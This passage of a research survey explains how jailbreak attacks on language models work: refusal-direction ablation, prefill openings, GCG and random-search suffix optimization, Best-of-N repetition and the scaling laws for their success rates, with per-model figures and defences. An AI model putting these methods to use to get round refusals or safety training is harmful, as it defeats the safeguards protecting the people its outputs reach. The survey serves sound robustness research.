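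They tested the first idea on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. One attack told the model to begin with a harmless-looking phrase that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. GPT-4 complied with 7 requests, compared with 2 when a plain greeting replaced the phrase. Another attack imposed style rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. It succeeded on 8 requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. Since the reversed version was about as long and as odd as the original, the content of the rules must have mattered. The result for the opening phrase also suggests that content matters, but a difference of five requests could partly be chance.

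To test mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded replies. This worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of requests to Anthropic's Claude v1.3. It worked on only 3% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model could not handle the encoding. A more capable model can therefore be open to attacks that a weaker one fails to understand. On GPT-4, the attack worked on 9% of requests when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the reply was. Wei and colleagues take the benefit of an encoded reply as a sign that what the model has already written affects whether it refuses, which fits the evidence on fixed openings.

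Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against Claude v1.3, and at least one succeeded against GPT-4. The researchers had no access to either model's training data, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits mismatched generalization and reports supporting evidence from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

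### A direction for refusal

Looking inside models shows more directly how refusal can be separated from the ability to produce the refused output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal vectors over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. They repeated this at different layers and token positions to get candidate directions, then chose the one that best controlled refusal on separate requests.

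To remove a direction *r̂* of length one from an internal vector *h*, they subtracted the part of *h* that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

If a model's activation *h* is (3, 4) and the refusal direction *r̂* is (1, 0), removing the part of *h* that lies along *r̂* leaves (0, 4). Doing this at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

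The models kept most of their other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, although truthfulness scores fell by up to 3.5. Refusal could therefore be largely separated from the skills a harmful answer would use. Arditi and colleagues also found that text could produce a similar internal change. In one small Qwen model, the single optimized string they examined, added after a harmful request, suppressed the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Random text of the same length did not.

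Even in the original study, removing the direction did not end all refusals. Without it, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 23% with its default one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous, impossible and incomplete requests. Many of these directions differed substantially, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Removing the safety direction largely ended safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30–50% of requests in several other categories. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

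In some newer models, removing a single direction is not enough to stop refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the direction found at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing another candidate direction eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied how fixed openings affect refusal and found the refusal signal spread over many directions. Strengthening one of them during an attack restored no refusals, so protecting a single direction would be a poor defence against prefilling.

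It is less clear how a compliant opening affects the model's representation of harm. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a simple classifier distinguished harmful from safe requests before the reply began, but did only slightly better than chance after a compliant opening. It was trained on vectors from before the reply, so the information may have moved rather than disappeared. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, in work that *Minionese* also describes, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

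### Does the finding still hold?

Fixed openings still work on most open-weight models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests. They used 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, and counted a request as a success if any version produced a reply that two judge models both rated as strongly helpful for harm. By this measure, the success rate approached 100% for nearly all the models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

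An attacker with 115 attempts has an advantage even without prefilling, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no fixed opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, so prefilling could raise its rate only a little. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently without prefilling, so for them the comparison shows that prefilling itself had a real effect.

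The crudest openings have become less effective. Across six recent models, a generic statement of willingness succeeded on an average of 20% of requests, compared with 74% for the best kind of opening. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were sometimes harder to attack. Fixing the start of GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning worked on 25% of requests, but the rate rose to at least 99% when the attack skipped the reasoning stage. The general openings succeeded least often against Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%, though openings tailored to it succeeded more often than any single general kind. For several reasoning models, many successes consisted of harmful text in the reasoning, which a person running the model can read, followed by a refusal in the final answer.

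Results for models available through providers' interfaces vary even more. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested three models on 100 harmful requests. Fixed openings succeeded on 78–83% of them with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 19–56% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but on only 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Supplying harmful reasoning without an opening had almost no effect on any of the three. Supplying both raised the rate to as much as 99% on Gemini and 76% on DeepSeek, while Claude stayed at 1% or below. Brůna and colleagues suggest that reasoning alone had little effect because it ended at a complete sentence, where a refusal could still follow, whereas the opening broke off mid-sentence. They did not confirm this by measuring token probabilities.

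Researchers have also made refusal deeper on purpose. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed the refusal direction at random layers and positions during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without relying on it. They report that this cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, combined a risk classifier with a copy of the model trained on recoveries. On Llama 3 8B, their system lowered the success rate of fixed openings from 69–82% to 3–6%. The recovery-trained copy alone lowered it to 0.6%, so the rest of the system was not needed against this attack.

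Another approach trains the model to assess a request before deciding how to answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions' predictions spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. This protects the opening better than a stock refusal phrase does, but after the decision the two versions gradually return to predicting much the same text.

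Shallow refusal is still common, at least in open-weight models released up to early 2026, but next-token prediction does not make it unavoidable. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a deployed model can resist simple fixed openings, although the attacks' low success rate doesn't show whether deeper training, detection of the inserted text or some other safeguard is responsible. Outsiders cannot repeat the token-by-token comparison on it without the probabilities of both its base and aligned versions. Many newer commercial models cannot even be tested by supplying an opening. According to Brůna and colleagues, OpenAI's interfaces ignore a supplied opening and some later Claude models reject one. An attacker then has to find a prompt that leads the model to write the opening itself.

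## How do attackers search for prompts that shift the probabilities?

People usually find jailbreaks by trial and error, but a program can search for them too, because it can calculate how probable a compliant opening is under one prompt and compare that with another. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, treated the search as an optimization problem. Their method leaves a harmful request unchanged, adds a short string of tokens after it, called a suffix, and searches for the suffix that minimizes a loss:

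$$L(x) = -\log P(t \mid q, x)$$

Here *q* is the request, *x* is the suffix and *t* is the target, an opening for the model's reply that agrees to the request and restates it. This is the pretraining loss on a text the attacker chooses, but the attacker adjusts the prompt instead of the model's parameters.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a harmful answer and expected the rest to follow once that opening was likely. They did not target a complete answer because a request has many possible answers, and the model may be much more likely to give one the attacker did not think of. Targeting only the first word would have been too loose, since a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless would also make a first word that signals agreement more likely.

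### Greedy coordinate gradient

In an attack on an image classifier, a program can make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, depending on which change helps the attack. Text can't be adjusted gradually like this, because a token can only be swapped for another whole token. Trying every possible suffix is also impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change just one token in a twenty-token suffix, and testing each would mean running the model on it.

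Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses calculus to decide which alternatives to test. It represents each position in the suffix as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for all others. The model's arithmetic also works with fractions in this list, although no text corresponds to them. A program can therefore calculate how fast the loss would change as each entry grew, which is the gradient *g*. Extending that slope to a full swap from token *a* to token *b* gives an estimate of the change in loss:

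$$\Delta L \approx g_b - g_a$$

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate is often wrong because it uses a slope that holds for tiny changes to predict the effect of replacing a whole token, so GCG uses the estimates only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss, and starts the next round from there.

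Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and that the current suffix is A A, with a loss of 5.0. The target opening then has a probability of *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7%. With invented numbers, one round might look like this:

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A to B | −2.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| First A to C | −1.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Second A to B | +0.5 | 5.5 | not tested |
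| Second A to C | −1.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Changing the first A to B looks best from the gradient, but the actual loss for that swap is 4.6. Changing the second A to C gives 3.2, so the suffix becomes A C and the probability of the opening rises to 4.1%. The program then calculates new gradients, since a swap that was useless next to A may be useful next to C. GCG keeps the best swap tested in each round, even if the previous suffix had a lower loss, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

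In the original experiments, each search ran for 500 rounds and tested 512 swaps per round, or 256,000 in total. One test required the model to output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chatbot, and on 57% with Llama 2 7B Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tests swaps at only one position, chosen in advance, succeeded on 25% and 3%. Two methods that treated tokens as continuous quantities during the search never produced an exact string. Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests at once. The suffix worked on 98% of 100 requests that the search had not used with Vicuna, and on 84% with Llama 2.

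### How far can a few tokens move a probability?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used GCG to study steering in general, without harmful requests or refusals. They borrowed the idea of reachability from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft. Given a fixed text *x*₀, a token *y* is reachable with *k* tokens if some prompt *u* of at most that length, placed before the text, makes *y* the most probable next token:

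$$\arg\max_v P(v \mid u, x_0) = y$$

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. Adding at most ten tokens could make the actual next word the model's first choice in over 97% of 5,000 cases. For the 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely, this worked at least 85% of the time.

In the harder test, Bhargava and colleagues drew target tokens evenly from the whole ranking of next tokens by probability. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so a typical target started tens of thousands of places down. They still found prompts that made 46% of these targets the most likely next token on Falcon 7B. For some of the least likely tokens, this took four added tokens or fewer. The true share of reachable targets may be higher, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

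Among the tokens the search reached, a token's starting rank hardly predicted how long a prompt it needed. This fits poorly with the view that a prompt acts as evidence about its writer, under which rarer behaviour takes more text to bring out. The comparison is loose, since a token's rank is not its probability and a single token is not a behaviour. But a string found by search need not resemble anything a person would write, so it may also work in ways this view does not cover.

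The same study proves a limit on steering for a single layer of a transformer's attention mechanism. The fixed text contributes a component to the layer's output that points away from the output the attacker wants. If *d* is the size of that component at any position, the wanted output is unreachable whenever

$$d > k\gamma$$

where γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's parameters and the largest size a token's vector can have. Doubling the number of added tokens doubles the limit, so longer prompts rule out fewer outputs. A complete model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, and the theorem does not identify any token that the whole model could never produce.

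These experiments used base models and targeted a single output token, so they don't directly test refusals. But they show that a token's low probability offers little protection by itself when the attacker can compute gradients.

### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

GCG needs the model's weights, but a suffix that works on one model sometimes works on another. To encourage this, Zou and colleagues added up the losses from 25 requests on several open-weight models and searched for a suffix that lowered the total. They then sent the results to commercial models with 388 other harmful requests:

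| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if at least one suffix worked, which gives the attacker more chances. Google's PaLM 2 also gave eight replies to each prompt. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack did well on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's output and may have inherited some of its weaknesses. The attack rarely worked on Claude 2, so it does not always transfer to other models.

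Searching for longer did not always improve transfer either. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models levelled off. The later swaps apparently exploited details of the source models that the commercial ones did not share. An attacker may not need many source models, though. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a suffix that GCG finds using only one model and one request can work on other models and requests.

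### Searching with output probabilities

Some providers have let callers see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which developers use to measure a model's confidence. An attacker can use these probabilities to search for adversarial prompts without access to the model's weights. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) did this with random search. Their program changed a few tokens at random in a suffix added to the prompt, and kept the change if it raised the log-probability of one token that would begin a compliant reply.

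The probabilities are useful because they show an attacker's progress long before the replies do. Suppose a change to the suffix doubles the chance of a compliant first token, from one in a million to two in a million. The log-probability rises by 0.69, which the attacker can see after a single query. An attacker who saw only the replies would need millions of them to notice the difference.

Andriushchenko and colleagues combined random search with a hand-written prompt and tested it on 50 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest score for harmfulness. On Llama 3 8B, the hand-written prompt alone never worked, but adding random search raised the success rate to 100%. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate with random search was 50%, or 100% when the search started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. On GPT-4 Turbo, a version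 of GPT-4 available only through OpenAI's interface, the rate rose from 28% to 96%.

The results depended heavily on the starting prompt. GPT-4o refused every request with the standard hand-written prompt, and adding random search helped little. A prompt written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests by itself and on all of them with random search. The 100% success rates therefore reflect the skill of the people who wrote the prompts as well as the optimization.

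OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top twenty tokens, but the researchers could usually word the prompt so that the target token was among them. Noise was a bigger problem. The log-probabilities varied when they sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature 0, so the program could count a random fluctuation as an improvement.

Hiding the probabilities prevents this search but doesn't make a model more resistant to other attacks. Anthropic did not provide probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tried suffixes found on GPT-4, along with the hand-written prompt and repeated attempts. These attacks succeeded on 96–100% of requests for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

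A provider also has to consider what attackers can learn from its other settings. Earlier attacks on OpenAI models used a setting that let callers add a constant to chosen logits. OpenAI later stopped this setting from affecting the reported log-probabilities, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that those attacks stopped working.

### A likely opening is not a harmful answer

The loss in GCG measures only the probability of the target opening, and the model can still continue harmlessly after it. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that made the target opening more than 60% likely, close to ideal by GCG's measure, but the model completed the reply harmlessly.

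A suffix can also make a model answer off topic, as Zou and colleagues had feared. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a search for a universal suffix on two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models complied, but their answers covered unrelated topics such as fitness tips. Their average harm scores were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

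GCG's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Qwen3 8B with 50 harmful requests. The success rate was 74% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 24% when a classifier trained on human preferences judged the replies, and 28% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Many early studies of GCG used the first method, so their figures probably overstate how often the attack obtained a useful harmful answer.

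Geisler and colleagues replaced the target opening with an objective that rewards the whole reply:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid q, x)}[R(y)]$$

*R*(*y*) is a judge model's harm score for the reply *y*. If the score equals the probability that the reply is harmful, the objective is the total probability of a harmful reply. Suppose harmful replies always start with the target opening. One suffix makes that opening 60% likely, but only 5% of the replies that start with it are harmful, for a total of 3%. Another suffix makes the opening 20% likely, and 80% of those replies are harmful, for a total of 16%. The second suffix scores higher on the new objective, whereas the first has the lower loss under GCG's original method.

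No program can average over every possible reply, so the method samples a few and weights each by its own score minus the average score of the others. With three replies scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the weights are 0.75, −0.15 and −0.6. The search then favours swaps that make the first reply more probable and the other two less so. This applies REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning technique, to the prompt rather than the model's parameters.

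Early in an attack, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal with a score close to zero, which gives the search nothing to work with. Geisler and colleagues therefore also include a ready-made reply, usually the old target opening. They tested the method on 200 harmful requests and scored only the greedy reply to each:

| Model | Target opening | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
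| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful output. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the search started from harmful answers that the unprotected model had given. This last figure is not comparable with the 2%, because it covers only requests on which the attack had already worked against the unprotected model.

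The objective seems to matter more than the gradient. On Llama 3 8B, completely random swaps did much better than ordinary GCG when the program used the new objective to choose among them. This helps explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues could succeed with random search.

The reason the new objective works is less clear. Beyer and colleagues followed the replies of Llama 3.1 8B during GCG attacks and found that the search mainly made refusals rarer. Replies that complied were no more likely to be seriously harmful at the end of an attack than at the beginning. The pattern was much the same with Geisler and colleagues' objective, although Beyer and colleagues had expected a change because that objective rewards harm directly.

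Beyer and colleagues also tested an objective that spreads the probability of the first token over as many candidates as possible, using no target text or judge. With 50 sampled replies per request, five rounds of search on Llama 3.1 8B gave a success rate of 64%, compared with 46% for the usual target opening. With a single reply after 250 rounds, the new objective's rate was 29%, compared with 37% for the target opening. The new objective makes compliance possible without making it the most likely outcome, so it suits an attacker who can sample many replies.

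### How do these searches fare on newer models?

Standard GCG has done poorly on some recent open-weight models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with GPT-4o as the judge, the attack got harmful replies from GPT-OSS-20B to 4% of general harmful requests and 12% of requests for harmful code. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rates were 40% and 63%.

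Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. But they tested only three models, each from a different developer, and the models also differed in their training. They also tried less than a tenth as many swaps as Zou and colleagues, so an attacker who tried more might have done better.

Better search methods have since achieved much higher success rates on related models. *Claudini* (2026) compared more than 30 existing methods with new ones designed by AI agents. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of test requests and the best new one on 80%. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, the rates were 82% and 100%. In both tests, the attacker wanted one short, fixed output, so making that output likely was enough. The results do not show how often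 these methods would obtain a long harmful answer.

Researchers are still improving GCG. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging the loss over many requests gives too much weight to the easy ones, and that following one suffix for a long time misses better ones. They report that trying many short searches and continuing only the promising ones gives higher success rates in less time.

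Even so, other methods work better than gradient search against current systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable". They add that automated attacks are slow and expensive, and that human experts routinely do better. They generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, such as having another language model propose new prompts based on how earlier ones scored.

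Such methods are also more practical against leading commercial models, whose weights are private and which often no longer return probabilities. An attacker can still transfer suffixes from open models or judge each prompt by the replies it gets. But later prompts are not necessarily better than earlier ones. Of the attacks Beyer and colleagues compared, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR (which uses a second language model to reword requests) consistently improved on their first prompt. Some of the others began with hand-written prompts that already worked well, and part of their success may have come from making more attempts.

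## How much does an attacker gain by trying again and again?

An attacker needs only one success, so a model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 may still give it away to someone patient. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400. The attempts can be fresh replies to the same prompt or replies to different versions of it. The replies have to differ, though, because if the software returns an identical reply every time, a hundred attempts give the attacker no better chance than one.

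When *Np* is well below one, the formula gives a chance of success of about *Np*, which is *N* times the chance from a single attempt. A prompt that raises the log-odds of success by log *N* has the same effect. A hundred attempts are therefore equivalent to raising the log-odds by about 4.6 nats, slightly less than the 5 nats carried by each sentence of the prompt in the earlier mixture example. Ten thousand attempts are equivalent to 9.2 nats.

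### Why average success rates mislead

The formula applies to one request with one success rate, but a benchmark contains requests of unequal difficulty. Suppose that half the requests have a success rate of 10% per attempt and the other half 0.01%. The average is then about 5%. Putting this average into the formula gives a very different result from applying the formula to each half and then averaging:

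| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | True ASR | ASR predicted from the average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

Using the average always overestimates the true rate when requests differ, because extra attempts at a request that has already succeeded add nothing. The table also shows why a curve that has flattened may rise again. Someone who stopped at 1,000 attempts might conclude that nearly half the requests were safe, although most of those would succeed within 10,000.

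The same effect appears with real defences. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on Gemma 2 9B, yet 12 of the 100 requests got through at least once in 100 attempts. If every request had the same 0.2% chance of success on each attempt, about 18 would be expected to get through. Calculating from the average success rate therefore overstates what repetition achieves.

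### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known test of repetition is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). They took 159 harmful requests and made small random changes to the text of each, such as to its capitalization, while keeping it readable. For each request, they sent the model new versions until it gave a harmful reply or they had made 10,000 attempts. The method uses no gradients, output probabilities or information from earlier failures.

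With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack in "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each original request once succeeded on only 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 8B model protected by circuit breakers. Much of the gain came in the first hundred attempts, which were enough for 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where they cost about $9. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models resist the attack.

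Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as a first judge and then reviewed every apparent success by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, although they describe most successes as comprehensive. Requests that needed many attempts on one model usually needed many on others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. This suggests that difficulty depends partly on the request itself. The correlations were lower for the model with circuit breakers, at 0.3 to 0.5, so that defence seems to have changed which requests were difficult.

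#### Does the gain come from the prompts or the random draws?

Both the prompt and the random draw of each reply varied between attempts. To separate their effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent the unchanged text requests 500 times at temperature 1. On the three models they highlight, varying the prompts gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeating them unchanged. Repeating an unchanged request at temperature 0 raised the success rate very little.

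The researchers then ran the full attack at temperature 0, so that nearly all the variation came from the prompts. On text models, the success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). They considered this loss surprisingly small. Changing the prompt can therefore replace most of the randomness that a higher temperature would supply.

However, prompts that had succeeded once often failed when the researchers sent them again. At temperature 1, successful text prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable patterns. They found no clear link between the kind of change and the content of the request,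 and the models could not distinguish successful prompts from unsuccessful ones.

But the prompts did matter. If a request succeeded after 500 attempts purely by luck, the winning prompt should work again only about once in 500 tries. A repeat rate of 30% is far higher than luck alone would produce for such difficult requests, so the attack probably also finds some unusually effective prompts, though without learning what makes them effective.

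A better starting prompt greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a many-shot jailbreaking prompt alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but when Hughes and colleagues added it to their method, the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests fell from about 6,000 to 274. The formula predicts such a drop when a prompt raises *p*, because the number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/*p* when *p* is small.

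### What shape is the curve?

Tests with 10,000 attempts per request are expensive, and a determined attacker might make more. Researchers have therefore tried to predict success at large *N* from smaller tests. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their results:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = cN^{-d}$$

Here *c* sets the starting level and *d* sets how fast the success rate approaches 100%. Fitting this curve to the two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, gives a *d* of about 0.28. The curve would give 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. When the researchers fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts on text models, their forecasts for 10,000 were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They were consistently too low for models on which attacks ended with high success rates.

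It is not obvious why a power law should appear. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1−*p*)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. But after *N* attempts at every request in a benchmark, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/*N*. The shape of the overall curve therefore depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero, and researchers disagree about that.

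#### A fixed power law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1−*p*)ᵇ⁻¹, where *a* and *b* are constants. Averaging (1−*p*)ᴺ over this distribution gives the share of requests that resist all *N* attempts:

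$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, the result is a power law with exponent *a*. A small *a* means that many requests have success rates near zero, so the remaining failures disappear slowly. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@*N*) nearly equals 1 − ASR@*N*, and this law has the same form as the one Hughes and colleagues found by fitting.

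To forecast the share of requests that will resist *N* attempts, Feng and colleagues make *n* attempts at each request, estimate *a*, and multiply the share still unbroken by (*n*/*N*)ᵃ. If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and *a* is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.316, or about 13%. A simpler method would calculate each request's chance of breaking within *N* attempts as 1−(1−*p*)ᴺ, where *p* is its observed success rate. This would leave the forecast at 40% or slightly more, because any request with no success in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, and so a predicted chance of zero however many attempts follow.

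The tests of both methods covered three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) and two judges, and used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000. The simpler method was off by an average of 12.04 percentage points. The new method was off by an average of 1.66 points, based on the errors listed for the twelve combinations. The paper's abstract gives the same figure, but its introduction wrongly gives 1.25. The new method's largest single error was about 6 points.

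The same tests show that trying each attack only once can misidentify the more dangerous one. On GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text worked less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 their success rate under one judge was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

#### A switch to exponential growth

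Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks change the form of the curve. In their theory, the share of requests that resist *N* attempts is approximately

$$C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}$$

for large *N*. The constant μ depends on the safest requests. If some have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the result is a power law. If an attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

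If every request had at least a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, no more than 0.004% of requests would resist 1,000 attempts. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and *C* = 1, about 3% would resist.

Halder and colleagues found that, without an added adversarial string, an attacker's chance of success grows slowly with the number of tries, following a power law. Adding a string optimized with GCG made it grow much faster on the small model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. On GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, growth stayed close to a power law even with an adversarial string. They conclude that the growth pattern depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's alignment.

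#### An exponent that keeps changing

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both accounts. In its model, the logarithms of the success rates follow a bell curve across requests. This makes requests with extremely low success rates rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises slowly with log *N* instead of staying fixed. The model uses an idea from physics, treating each reply as an attempt to cross a barrier between safe and unsafe text, but its forecast depends mainly on the distribution of success rates.

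Biroli tested this on two Qwen2.5 models with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 random variations of each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and it did not level off. When Biroli's model was fitted to 100 variations per request, its forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken after more attempts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method's forecasts were typically off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two Qwen models. On the smaller one, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The choice of law therefore matters most for long-range forecasts.

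The exponential growth also appeared in these data, but Biroli attributes it to the size of the benchmark. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once attempts have broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that request alone, and the unbroken share becomes

$$\frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{P}$$

where *P* is the number of requests and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the hardest one's success rate. This is exponential whatever law governs a larger population. The invented benchmark in the table above behaves this way too: once the easy half has fallen, only one success rate is left.

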